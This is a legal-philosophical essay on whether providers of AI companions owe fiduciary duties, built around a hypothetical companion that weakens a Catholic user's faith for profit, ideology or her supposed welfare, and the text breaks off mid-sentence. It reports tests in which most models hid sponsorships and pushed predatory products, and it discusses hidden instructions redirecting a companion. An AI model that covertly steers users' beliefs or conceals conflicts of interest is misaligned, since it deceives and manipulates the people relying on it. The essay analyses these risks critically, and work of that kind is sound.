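# Fiduciary duties for AI assistants and companions as limits on influence over users' beliefs

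## What a fiduciary is, and how the idea reached digital services

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act for another person who relies on their judgment. That other person is called the beneficiary. Since the early 2000s, legal scholars have argued that some online businesses should owe similar duties to their users, at first because those businesses hold so much personal data. The proposal now extends to the companies behind AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks, and AI companions, conversational systems for a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. The duties would fall on the provider, the company that controls the system's training, persona, memory and updates.

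Fiduciary law grew up around money, property, health and secrets. A companion can also affect what its user believes, and it is much less clear what the law of trustees and doctors has to offer there. Take a practising Catholic who has talked to a companion every day for eight months. She talks to it about her faith, and its replies weaken that faith. Call this the test conversation. It has four variants, which differ in why the replies came out as they did:

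- In the profit variant, doubt keeps her chatting, and the provider earns more from users who chat longer.
- In the ideology variant, the provider wants to spread its own outlook and has trained the companion to promote it. It makes no money from doing so.
- In the welfare variant, the companion assesses her faith as harmful to her (it makes her anxious and guilty, say) and its replies aim to loosen its hold.
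- In the invitation variant, she asked for the best case against Catholicism and the companion gave it.

The text on her screen could be the same in all four variants. Would a fiduciary duty on the provider forbid any of them, and on what ground? Her religion is a deep commitment, meaning a moral or religious conviction by which a person judges what is good for them, so a rule that the provider must serve her good does not settle which variants are forbidden. The law also cannot simply ban replies that weaken a faith, because in the invitation variant she wanted to hear them. The duty would have to target steering, which means moving a user's beliefs towards a result that someone else has chosen.

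### What a fiduciary owes

A trustee holds and manages property for someone else, such as a child whose parents have died. A doctor decides which tests a patient needs, and a lawyer runs a case that the client may barely follow. Each has power over something important to the beneficiary, who is badly placed to check how they use it. Balkin (2015), a constitutional scholar at Yale, adds that professionals expect and encourage people to trust them. Their duties arise from this position of power and trust.

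| Duty | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting one's own or a third party's interests above the beneficiary's | A trustee may not sell the trust's house to himself at a bargain price |
| Care | Acting with competence, and finding out what competent judgment requires | A doctor checks which drugs a patient already takes before prescribing another |
| Candour | Telling the beneficiary the facts they need to protect their interests | A lawyer who has missed a filing deadline tells the client |
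| Good faith | Using one's authority only for purposes that the relationship authorises | A trustee with power to pay for a young woman's education may not withhold the money because she has left his church |
| Confidentiality | Keeping what the beneficiary discloses, and not using it against them | A doctor does not tell a patient's employer about her diagnosis |

A trustee who withholds money from a young woman because he disapproves of her religion breaches his duty even if he gains nothing, because nobody gave him the power for that purpose. This matters when an AI assistant influences users' beliefs for ideological reasons, since there may be no profit involved.

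Loyalty usually requires more than not taking the beneficiary's money. Balkin (2014) explains in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that the fiduciary must also avoid conflicts of interest, situations in which the fiduciary's own interest could affect judgment exercised for the beneficiary.

A seller at arm's length owes far less. A car dealer may not lie about the mileage, but may push the model with the best margin and not mention a cheaper one across the road. The best-known statement of the difference comes from the New York Court of Appeals in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan, and Morton Meinhard put up half the money to rebuild and run it. They shared the profits and losses, but Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, with less than four months of the lease left, the owner approached Salmon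 about a new, much larger lease that included the neighbouring lots. Salmon signed it through his own company, and Meinhard heard about it in February, after the deal was done.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Salmon had to share the new lease. Strangers could have competed for it in secret, but a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", a stricter standard than ordinary commercial honesty. Cardozo accepted that Salmon had probably not meant to defraud anyone. He also refused to consider whether Meinhard would have won the lease had he known about it, because losing the chance to compete was enough. Salmon's exclusive control made his duty to disclose even clearer, since Meinhard had no other way of finding out.

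Applied to companions, that reasoning would mean a user did not have to prove malice. Because only the provider knows how it trains and updates the system, it would also have a reason to tell users. But loyalty covers only what belongs to the relationship. Cardozo assumed that Salmon could have kept the opportunity for himself if the owner had offered him a building somewhere far away. It is an open question whether a user's religion belongs to her relationship with a companion, even if she chooses to discuss it with the companion.

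### Fiduciaries by category and fiduciaries on the facts

Some relationships are fiduciary by legal category. Trustees, executors and guardians owe fiduciary duties because of their role, and the beneficiary need not show that she actually trusted them. In other cases, a court finds a fiduciary relationship based on how two people dealt with each other, as it might where an elderly man has let a neighbour run all his finances. Canadian lawyers call this an "ad hoc" fiduciary relationship, and *Data Fiduciaries and Privacy Protection in the Digital Age*, a Canadian Bar Association prize essay, considers digital companies as possible ad hoc fiduciaries.

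The distinction also affects how strict the duty is. Judge Andrews, dissenting in Meinhard v. Salmon, pointed out that courts apply the rule to trustees, executors and guardians without asking whether they acted in good faith or caused injury. Between partners or co-owners, courts more often consider the circumstances and require only fair dealing.

The provider of a companion fits none of these traditional categories, so unless a legislature created a new one, a user would have to rely on the facts of her case. But Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, stresses in a post for his training company, TeachPrivacy, that the list of fiduciary relationships is open and that judges weigh factors such as trust and vulnerability. He quotes a 1972 New York decision, *Mobil Oil v. Rubenfeld*, under which neither party may "exert influence or pressure upon the other", or take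 selfish advantage of the other's trust, except in the utmost good faith. Read literally, that covers influence over beliefs as well as over bargains. But the good-faith exception might permit the welfare variant, and one sentence from a case brought by an oil company is weak authority for a rule about religious conversation.

### From personal data to conversation

Solove credits the earliest version of the proposal to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who observed in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Solove reached the idea independently in his book *The Digital Person* (2004), after remembering Cardozo's line from a class on corporations. He argued that the law should treat companies that collect and use personal information as fiduciaries of the people that information describes. He was less interested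 in extending existing doctrine than in borrowing its central idea, that people with great power over others should meet a higher standard than the market's.

In his March 2014 post, Balkin set out the concept of the information fiduciary, a business that owes fiduciary duties because people entrust it with personal data. He developed the concept in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Balkin based these duties on users' trust and dependence, and he wanted privacy protections that would withstand challenges under the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. He did not propose that Facebook or Google owe users everything a doctor owes patients, and he thought their duties of candour and the limits on their self-dealing might have to be different because these businesses depend on trade secrets.

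Balkin extended the idea to AI early. In an October 2016 lecture, *The Three Laws of Robotics*, he included information fiduciaries among the principles that should govern how people use robots, algorithms and AI agents. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes him applying the concept to smart appliances and personal robots. He also warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the habit of attributing human intention and agency to a machine as though a little person sat inside it. On that view, the fiduciary duty belongs to the company that built a companion, and it makes no sense to ask whether the companion itself is loyal in the way a friend is.

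Meanwhile, the worry had widened from leaked data to how companies treat their users. In a later essay, *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin wrote that social media's business model encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users, which is close to the incentive in the profit variant. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty that would restrict both data processing and the design of digital tools when either conflicts with the best interests of the people who trust the company. Solove's post starts from a remark by Nita Farahany of Duke University: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." The post applies the argument for such duties to chatbots, especially those that people use for health advice or therapy.

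### Facebook and the voters

Within months of Balkin's post, the discussion included influence over political conduct. In June 2014, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain published *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* in The New Republic. He started from an experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) had reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

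On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, the researchers randomly divided all American adults who opened Facebook into three groups. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote. It included a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the friends' pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records.

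People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group, though with a standard error of 0.17, this direct effect could plausibly have been anywhere from under 0.1 to about 0.7 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the version with faces brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, or 340,000 in total. Zittrain's article gives the figures as 60,000 and "an additional 340,000", which a reader could add up to 400,000, but in the original paper 340,000 is the sum. These totals leave out registered voters whom the team could not match to a record, so the true number may be higher.

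The result held up reasonably well when Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017) reports an increase of 0.24 points, or about 270,000 votes in all. The simplest comparison between the groups was too noisy to rule out chance, but the effect was statistically significant after the team adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

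Zittrain asked readers to imagine that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, favoured one candidate and showed the voting prompt only to users whose "likes" suggested that they agreed with him. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering. Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics* quotes his definition from the *Harvard Law Review*, in which an intermediary selects what to present "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users". Nobody in the hypothetical reads anything false, and the people with most reason to complain never learn that the prompt existed. Existing privacy policies might permit this.

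Zittrain thought a law against the practice would be unwise, partly on free speech grounds. He preferred to offer tax breaks or legal immunities to companies that volunteered to become information fiduciaries. People who give investment advice have a similar choice between being advisers, who owe duties to their clients, and brokers, who in his account do not. Information fiduciaries would keep audit trails of how they used personal data and let users see unpersonalised results. Most important to Zittrain, they would give up any personalisation that served their own ideological goals.

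That commitment would cover the ideology variant of the test conversation almost word for word. It fits the other variants less well, because the provider in the profit variant has no ideological goal, and in the welfare variant it could say that it was serving the user. The experiment is also limited evidence about belief. It measured whether people voted, and a nudge can get someone to vote without changing her mind. Eight months of private conversation about God is a different kind of influence, and we can't estimate its strength from the Facebook figures.

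### Data, transactions and beliefs

A fiduciary duty on a provider might govern how it uses a user's data, what it gains from transactions with her, or how it influences her beliefs. Most of the law described so far concerns data and transactions. Confidentiality, for example, protects what a patient tells her doctor. Meinhard lost a business opportunity, and the court could give him half of it back, but a court has no comparable way to restore a user's lost faith.

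A duty about data would cover some steering of users' beliefs. Under Balkin's version, an information fiduciary may not use personal information against the user's interests, even if it never shows that information to anyone else. A companion would be using personal information if the Catholic user told it in month three that she felt a prayer had gone unanswered, and it brought this up in month eight because that was the argument most likely to move her. But the duty would not cover a provider that gave every religious user the same sceptical replies, because doing so would require no personal data.

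A rule about transactions would cover different cases from a rule about data. In the profit variant, a court could examine the provider's revenue, which is a familiar kind of evidence, particularly if the user renews a subscription because her doubts have left her with nobody else to talk to. In the ideology and welfare variants, she may buy nothing and lose no money, so the duty would have to protect her beliefs directly. Even the rule about data runs into this difficulty, because it forbids only uses that go against her interests, and someone has to decide whether losing her faith is against her interests.

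## Whether the provider of an AI companion is a fiduciary

No traditional category of fiduciary covers the provider of an AI companion, so the case for imposing fiduciary duties on it has to rest on its relationship with the user. Trust alone is weak evidence that this relationship is fiduciary, because people also trust their cars and newspapers, and carmakers and publishers are not considered fiduciaries.

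### Balkin's analogy with doctors and lawyers

Balkin asks whether an online business stands to its users roughly as a doctor stands to her patients. In outline, his argument runs:

1. Users depend on online services, as clients depend on a professional's expertise.
2. Users know far less than the company does. It keeps its operations secret, and they cannot monitor how it will use what it learns about them.
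3. The company encourages them to trust it.
4. Dependence, unequal knowledge and invited trust are what justify the fiduciary duties of doctors and lawyers.
5. So the company should owe fiduciary duties too, at least over the personal information it collects.

The Catholic user in the test conversation depends on her companion, cannot see how it works, and bought it as something to confide in. The premise that doctors and lawyers owe duties for these same reasons is easier to dispute. They also have long training, licences and professional bodies, and a critic could say that the law holds them to a higher standard because of these. Balkin replies that some fiduciary obligations arose long after the old professions did. He concludes that legislatures and courts can keep creating new ones if a business matters enough to people's lives and people have little choice but to trust it.

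He keeps the resulting duties narrow. A doctor has to actively use her skill for the patient's health, while an online business only has to avoid using personal information against the user, whether or not its terms of service promise this. Even the medical standard is weaker in practice, because American courts regularly call doctors fiduciaries but also regularly decline to enforce fiduciary duties against them.

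For Balkin, what businesses owe their users depends on the services they provide and "the kinds of dependence they produce and encourage." Size is irrelevant, so a start-up with a few thousand lonely customers could owe more than a much larger company. The provider of an AI companion would therefore owe its users a great deal, because it sells a continuing emotional relationship. But its duty would cover only how it handled personal information.

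### Lange's argument from the provider's undertaking

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, starts from the provider's continuing power over the system. Benjamin Lange is a philosopher at LMU Munich, and his "AI assistants" include companions, advisers and tutors. His argument has this form:

1. The provider has discretionary control over interests central to the user's welfare. It decides how the system behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and those decisions affect her mental health, judgment, time and attention.
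2. She is vulnerable to those decisions. She can change her settings, hold things back or leave, but this does not protect her from choices that the provider makes for reasons unrelated to her welfare.
3. She comes to rely on the provider's judgment as she invests information, shared history and emotion in the system.
4. The provider has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in her interest, and she reasonably relies on that undertaking.
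5. So the provider owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

Lange needs the premise about an undertaking because control over someone's welfare is too common to make whoever has it a fiduciary. He gives employment as a counterexample. An employer may decide a worker's hours, her pay and whether she keeps her job, but it isn't her fiduciary, because it hired her to work for the business and never undertook to run the business for her benefit.

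Few providers promise in writing to put users first, so Lange looks for that undertaking in the system's design. A company that builds a system for advice, companionship or support gives it an attentive, constant and concerned manner, which in every conversation invites the user to rely on it. Lange adds that teachers and doctors cannot rewrite the terms of their relationships on their own, whereas a provider sets the terms through its design and can change them later.

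He uses three factors to judge how strong an undertaking is:

- what the company built the system for, since a companion invites more reliance than a tool for one session
- how much disclosure and personalisation the system invites
- how continuous, and how long, the company designed the use to be

Fiduciary status is all or nothing, so once a system crosses the threshold, its provider owes all four duties. The same factors affect how demanding each duty is. A companion's provider therefore owes the same duties as the provider of a productivity assistant, but must show more care and candour.

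Lange's account may not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, when people run them on their own machines. He bases the duties on a company's continuing control over a system it hosts and maintains. If the Catholic user ran a companion on her own laptop, the company that trained the model could not read its memory or replace its persona overnight. Lange leaves open whether that company, the person who set the model up, or nobody would owe her fiduciary duties. This leaves a gap in the ideology variant, because a model trained to promote its maker's outlook would still promote it after being downloaded.

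The step from a caring manner to an undertaking is the hardest to accept. The presenter of a children's television programme is also attentive and constant, and some viewers rely on her, but the broadcaster has not agreed to put each viewer's interests first. A companion differs because it answers the user individually and invites her to disclose things, which is why Lange's disclosure factor matters so much. Another difficulty is that most companions appear to offer friendship, and the law does not ordinarily treat friends as fiduciaries. Lange cites the legal scholar Ethan Leib, who argues that friendship can create fiduciary obligations, but a court could accept that doctors have fiduciary duties and still reject Leib's view.

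Lange offers the four duties as standards for how companies should organise themselves. He does not predict what a court would do or set out a legal remedy for individual users.

### Whether courts could impose the duty now

William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that American courts can identify fiduciary relationships involving AI without a new statute, by examining the facts as they have long done in other unfamiliar settings. He thinks Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because social media platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation from the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Marks thinks the AI systems that companies now market as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate all three.

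A court would judge each deployment separately, looking at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. Marks describes a spectrum, from systems that a company deliberately markets for a traditional fiduciary role to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

The conversation can count as evidence of a fiduciary duty. Suppose a companion is advertised as light entertainment, but in the second month it tells the Catholic user that she can always bring it her doubts and get honest guidance. On Marks's approach, that statement can help create a duty for the deployer, the company that provides the system to her. Because the companion itself owes nothing, this is compatible with Balkin's warning against imagining a little person inside the machine.

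The deployer owes the user duties only within the functions its system took on, so it does not become her doctor or priest. Within that scope, Marks proposes a duty of loyalty that would forbid kickbacks, self-dealing and exploiting the user's emotional reliance. He also proposes a duty of confidentiality and a duty of care that reflects what the company built the system to do and what the system can actually do.

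In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson (2026) makes a related proposal, which he calls fiduciary design, for people who design these systems. He argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it gives a chatbot humanlike signs of understanding and the manner of an adviser. He expects readers to object that a chatbot is a tool, and that a hammer owes its owner nothing. He answers that the duty would fall on the companies that build and deploy the chatbot, and that a hammer does not offer guidance on every part of its owner's life or adapt to her psychology.

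Erickson wants systems to disclose conflicts of interest during the conversation. If someone asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, about Musk, it could remind her that it was unlikely to be neutral. He would require disclosure wherever a reasonable person would consider the system compromised by financial or political incentives. By extension, the companion in the ideology variant would have to disclose its provider's stake in the argument before it discussed Catholicism. Erickson does not want the system to become a moral authority, though. If someone asks about vaping, it should warn her and still give her the information.

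If duties follow from design, a provider can avoid them by making its product less like a confidant. That seems acceptable, because a plainer product also invites less reliance. It would be much worse if the provider kept the intimate manner and disclaimed responsibility in its terms of service. Marks rejects this as the sort of opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent. Lange likewise holds that an undertaking can bind a company even if the contract disavows it.

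Lange mentions a respectable opposing view but does not try to settle the matter. The law-and-economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which people would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Parties can normally change defaults by agreement, so on this view a disclaimer might work, but only if the user really agreed to it. A court could infer very little about what the Catholic user would have accepted from a clause on page thirty that she never opened. But a court following Marks would probably have to weigh a short notice shown before each conversation, since it is part of how the system presents itself.

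Courts have given Balkin's argument little direct support so far. An older post on the blog of the LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law. Its author thought Balkin's idea was more useful as a model for privacy legislation.

The best-known lawsuit over an AI companion did not test whether the provider was a fiduciary. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, after her fourteen-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims for wrongful death and for unfair and deceptive trade practices. The ruling shows that a claim about a companion's conversations can survive an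 early motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports, and the court dismissed the suit.

### Whether users understand what they have agreed to

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, criticized Balkin's analogy using Facebook, his own main example. Of their several objections, which include a conflict with duties to shareholders, the one most directly relevant to fiduciary status concerns the user's understanding. They argue that in a traditional fiduciary relationship, the beneficiary understands and approves the core terms.

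In *Symposium*, a blog post that introduced their article, Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collects data to classify their interests and traits. An overwhelming majority did not want the personalised advertisements on which its business was based. It is odd to say that people have entrusted themselves to a company under an arrangement that they had not noticed and would have refused.

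The objection doesn't hold for all fiduciary law. A trustee owes full duties to a two-year-old who inherits a house in trust, even though the child understands nothing about the trust. But a will or a court usually creates such a relationship for the child. When an adult chooses to enter a relationship, what she thought she was agreeing to is good evidence of what the other side undertook.

The best reply is that the user's ignorance is one reason to impose the duty. Cardozo was stricter with Salmon because Meinhard had no way of finding out about the new lease, and it would be perverse to release a company from its duties because it had kept its users ignorant. Pozen partly anticipated this in an interview with Andy Fitch. He argued that a patient knows less medicine than her doctor, but many Facebook users did not know how the platform basically operated or where its revenue came from.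 Companies, he said, had worked to create that ignorance. He would rather use the law to reduce it directly than leave it in place and require the company to be loyal.

The user of a companion is in a better position than those Facebook users. She knows what the product is for, and if she pays a subscription, she knows one way the provider makes money. She probably doesn't know what the provider rewarded in training, such as whether longer conversations counted as a success, which is the fact she most needs in the profit variant. So she has approved the relationship's purpose but not its incentives. That seems enough to hold the provider to the purpose and to require it to tell her about the incentives, but it gives the provider no basis for claiming she consented to them.

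Other parts of Khan and Pozen's case against treating Facebook as a fiduciary apply less well to companions. They say that doctors and lawyers exercise individual judgment for a client, whereas Facebook supplies access to a communications network. They also say that patients have to disclose private facts to get treated, whereas Facebook collects such facts because they are profitable. But a companion replies to one person at a time, and it can't discuss a user's unanswered prayer unless she mentions it. Some intimate disclosure is therefore part of the service, though the provider may keep far more information than the conversation requires.

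### Several companies behind one companion

Most of the arguments so far assume a single provider. In practice, one company may train a model, another may host it, and a third may turn it into a companion with a name and a personality. An objection from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, is that this arrangement divides the system's loyalty.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2026) applies agency law and the economics of delegation to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. He uses the standard American definition of agency, a fiduciary relationship in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under her control.

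One of Kolt's examples is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. It is unclear which methods she has authorised, when the system should ask for her consent again, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough, because they may fail when a system's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts at great speed and scale.

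A companion fits agency law badly because it does not represent the Catholic user to anyone, and she does not direct it as a client directs an estate agent. This is also a problem for Marks, who lists meaningful delegation among the requirements of fiduciary law. The closest comparison is probably a psychotherapist, whose patients make their own decisions but rely on the therapist's judgment about what to ask, what to challenge and when to stop. If that kind of reliance counts as delegation, the provider of a companion can be a fiduciary without being an agent. If a court required the power to act for the user, a travel-booking assistant would qualify more easily than a companion.

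Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), agree that AI agents fit agency law better than social media platforms did, because users now give them whole goals to pursue. But agency law assumes an identifiable agent who owes undivided loyalty to a principal. A trainer sets the model's parameters, a host decides how to serve it, a developer adds hidden instructions and tools, and the user types a request. None of these parties alone fills the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of the others.

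A single set of hidden instructions can redirect an AI system. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Most also promoted predatory services such as payday loans when instructed to. If instructions can change what a system says about religion as effectively as they change its product recommendations, a company could make a companion encourage religious doubt without training its own model.

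One reply is to give each party duties that match what it controls. In Lange's view, whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in choosing them, and whoever controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), similarly proposes that the company that trains an AI agent's model and the company that offers it to users should both be fiduciaries within the task the user delegates. Cheong and colleagues note that existing law also allows an agent to serve several principals if all of them give informed consent, but a companion's user can hardly consent to principals she hasn't been told about.

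Dividing the duties creates a problem for Lange's argument. He says that an undertaking turns control into a fiduciary relationship, but a company that trains a general model and sells access to it may never have presented anything to the Catholic user as a friend. It would then have control without an undertaking, like the employer in his counterexample. Marks's answer fits this case better, because the deployer chose the persona and presented it to her.

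The trainer may be liable even if it is not a fiduciary. Solove points out in his TeachPrivacy post that the law can hold outsiders responsible for a fiduciary's breach. In *Hammonds v Aetna* (1965), a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach his patient's confidence. Similarly, a trainer that knowingly helped a companion company exploit its users might be liable alongside the company. This liability would not extend to a trainer that slanted its model's treatment of religion without telling the deployer, since the deployer might then have committed no disloyal act for the trainer to assist. The deployer's duty of care would matter more in that case, because the deployer should have tested what it was selling.

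Together, these arguments answer most of the objection about divided loyalty. The user's position is still not easy, because she may have to work out which of several companies caused the companion's reply when she can't see any of their decisions.

### A companion, an assistant and a search engine

Suppose the Catholic user raised the same doubts about her faith with three different products.

| | Companion used daily for eight months | General assistant used for months | Single search query |
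|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Continuing company and emotional support | Help with almost any task | Finding a page or a quick answer |
| What she discloses | Worries, relationships, prayers | Work, plans, health questions, standing instructions | A few words |
| Her reliance | Daily and personal | Regular and mostly practical | Brief |
| Case for fiduciary duties | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

AI companions are the clearest case for treating a provider as a fiduciary. A companion meets all of Lange's factors, and a company that advertises it as someone to confide in is near the end of Marks's spectrum where duties are most likely. It is legally uncertain whether a court would treat an appearance of friendship as an undertaking, and whether it would require more delegation than a conversation involves.

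Lange thinks that a general assistant also crosses the threshold in ordinary use, once someone has used it for months, given it standing instructions and trusted it with personal context. That is plausible for the tasks the user relies on it for, but less secure for religion if the user has mostly worked on spreadsheets with it and asks about the resurrection once. However, a company that sells help with everything cannot easily say that any particular subject was outside the service. Much would depend on whether the assistant presented itself as a source of information or as a trusted guide when it answered.

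A single search meets almost none of the criteria for a fiduciary relationship. Balkin writes that having a search function should not by itself make an application an information fiduciary. Another LPE Project post argues that recommendation services ought to be loyal to their users, but that disloyalty is hard to define in terms courts could apply. A trustee can manage a trust well without buying its property, so banning such purchases barely hinders the work. But a search engine has to put some page about Catholicism first, and any order will suit some outlooks better than others. The answer could change if the query came from an account with ten years of search history, because the company would then hold the kind of personal record that Balkin worries about.

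The provider's fiduciary status would be the same in all four variants of the test conversation, since it depends on the relationship and not on why the companion gave a particular reply. The scope of the provider's duties is less certain. A provider could argue that religion was as remote from the relationship as a distant building would have been from Salmon's hotel, because it sold companionship and never offered to look after users' faith. That defence would be reasonable if the user had brought up her faith once and the companion had changed the subject, but much weaker if the companion had asked about her prayers for eight months and remembered the answers.

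## What loyalty would mean for moral and religious commitments

Suppose a court accepts that the provider is a fiduciary, and that eight months of talk about prayer have brought the Catholic user's religion within that relationship. The provider then owes her loyalty. When a trustee is disloyal with money, the beneficiary can usually point to a loss, or to a profit the trustee should not have made. Disloyalty to someone's faith is harder to define. Writers on AI and fiduciary duty describe at least three things loyalty could mean, which lead to different verdicts on the test conversation.

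### Three meanings of loyalty

In its narrowest sense, loyalty means freedom from conflicts of interest. A provider is loyal in this sense if no interest that could diverge from the user's, its own or a third party's, shapes how the companion treats her. The provider must tell her about any such interest it cannot remove. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) mainly discuss commercial conflicts, such as an assistant that recommends a worse product because the assistant's maker gets a kickback. They don't think disclosure alone is enough, because companies will either bury the notices or show so many that people ignore them. Their full definition also requires a loyal system to put the user's interests first, but they admit that "best interest" is much harder to define than a kickback.

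A conflict of interest can breach the duty of loyalty even if it does no damage. Lange's example is a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment that the trustee's profit had not influenced. For AI systems, Lange looks at what the company optimises for. Optimising for signals that track real benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signals, and relying on them is at first a question of competence rather than loyalty. The conflict arises when a company optimises for engagement because engagement brings in money.

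Loyalty can also mean serving the user's best interests. The provider must then use its control over the companion for her benefit, even if she has misjudged what would benefit her. Richards and Hartzog contrast this with obedience. A lawyer generally follows a client's instructions, even mistaken ones, whereas the trustee of a teenage orphan can refuse to buy him a sports car and spend the money on his education. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty for digital services, because few people understand these services well enough to give good instructions.

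Richards and Hartzog limit the duty to what the user has exposed to the company. A dating app must look after its users' interests in dating, but it does not have to remind them to brush their teeth. The duty would therefore cover the Catholic user's faith, but not the religion of a user who has discussed only football with his AI companion.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn the best-interests view into a procedure for engineers. The designer identifies the system's setting and users, then assesses the users' interests, combining them if there are several users. Loyalty means aligning the system with the resulting "assessed best interests", so it is limited by the accuracy of someone's estimate of what is good for the user.

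Finally, loyalty can mean that the provider may use its control only for purposes the user accepted when she entered the relationship or has accepted since. Lange calls this the duty of good faith and keeps it separate from loyalty, though he notes that some accounts treat it as part of loyalty. It belongs in the comparison because many people would call a companion disloyal if it worked towards something its user had never agreed to, however kind the motive.

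### The four variants under each meaning

The table assumes that the provider has not told the user what it is trying to achieve.

| Variant | Freedom from conflicts | Best interests | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ideology | Forbidden, if a wish to spread an outlook counts as an interest | Forbidden by her standard of what is good; perhaps permitted by the provider's | Forbidden |
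| Welfare | Permitted | Forbidden by her standard if it costs her the faith; perhaps required by a standard of mental health | Forbidden, unless she asked for this kind of help |
| Invitation | Permitted | Usually permitted | Permitted, within what she asked for |

Only the profit variant is disloyal under every meaning of loyalty. The provider earns more when the user doubts, which is a conflict of interest whether or not the doubt harms her, and she did not sign up to have her faith unsettled to make her chat longer. Under the best-interests meaning, the provider might argue that she must be benefiting because she keeps coming back. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company, Zmeta, that defends an addictive service in this way, and suggest that a court informed by research on addiction might find the company negligent. A duty to act for the user's benefit should also depend on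 what the provider was trying to do, as well as on how things turned out. Even if she was better off without her religion, as a committed atheist could think, the provider did not choose the replies for that reason.

Charging a subscription would not remove the conflict of interest. Aguirre and colleagues suggest tying a company's revenue to whether people use an assistant, so that the company earns nothing extra from how the assistant behaves. That could work for an assistant that books flights, but users renew a companion subscription because of how the companion behaves, so a provider could still profit from their doubts.

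A court that usually looks for financial conflicts, such as kickbacks, might see no conflict of interest in the ideology variant. A broader reading seems better, because someone who badly wants converts may give advice as slanted as that of someone paid on commission. The authorisation meaning of loyalty forbids this variant even without this broader reading, because she agreed to company and conversation and was never told about a campaign to change her beliefs.

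The meanings of loyalty differ most in the welfare variant. The provider has no conflict of interest, because it gains nothing from weakening her faith and may even lose a customer. If it had assessed her interests by her levels of anxiety and guilt, it might conclude that it was obliged to weaken her faith. Under the authorisation meaning, it may not do so unless she asked for exactly that help.

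The invitation variant passes in nearly every case. The exception is when the provider withholds the arguments because it thinks doubt would be bad for her. Asking for the case against Catholicism one evening also does not authorise months of reminders. And if she can hardly do without the companion, her consent may not be free, which is a matter for the law of undue influence.

### Whose standard of her good

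The best-interests column of the table is full of qualifications because a deep commitment is part of how a person decides what is good for her. The provider cannot first establish what is good for the Catholic user and then check whether her religion serves it. Losing her faith could count as an improvement by a standard of mental health, for instance if she slept better afterwards, but by her own standard it may be one of the worst things that could happen to her. A provider that must serve her best interests therefore has to either use her standard or impose another.

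Trustees can mostly avoid this choice. Benthall and Shekman describe the prudent investor rule, adopted by many US states, which ties a trustee's duty to modern portfolio theory, a method of balancing risk against return. If a beneficiary wants the trust to sell its shares in certain companies for political reasons, the trustee does not necessarily have to comply. This is tolerable because money is useful for almost any purpose. A beneficiary who hates oil companies can give the extra returns to a campaign against them. A conversation about God offers no similarly neutral benefit that the user could put toward whatever she believes in.

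Using the Catholic user's own standard seems more respectful, but the provider would have to interpret it. One Catholic may want a companion to keep her away from arguments against the Church, while another may think that a faith worth having should survive them. If the provider picked the stricter reading, it might refuse the user's request in the invitation variant and so enforce a version of Catholicism that she does not hold.

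Benthall and Shekman list three kinds of evidence about a person's interests, and each has known weaknesses:

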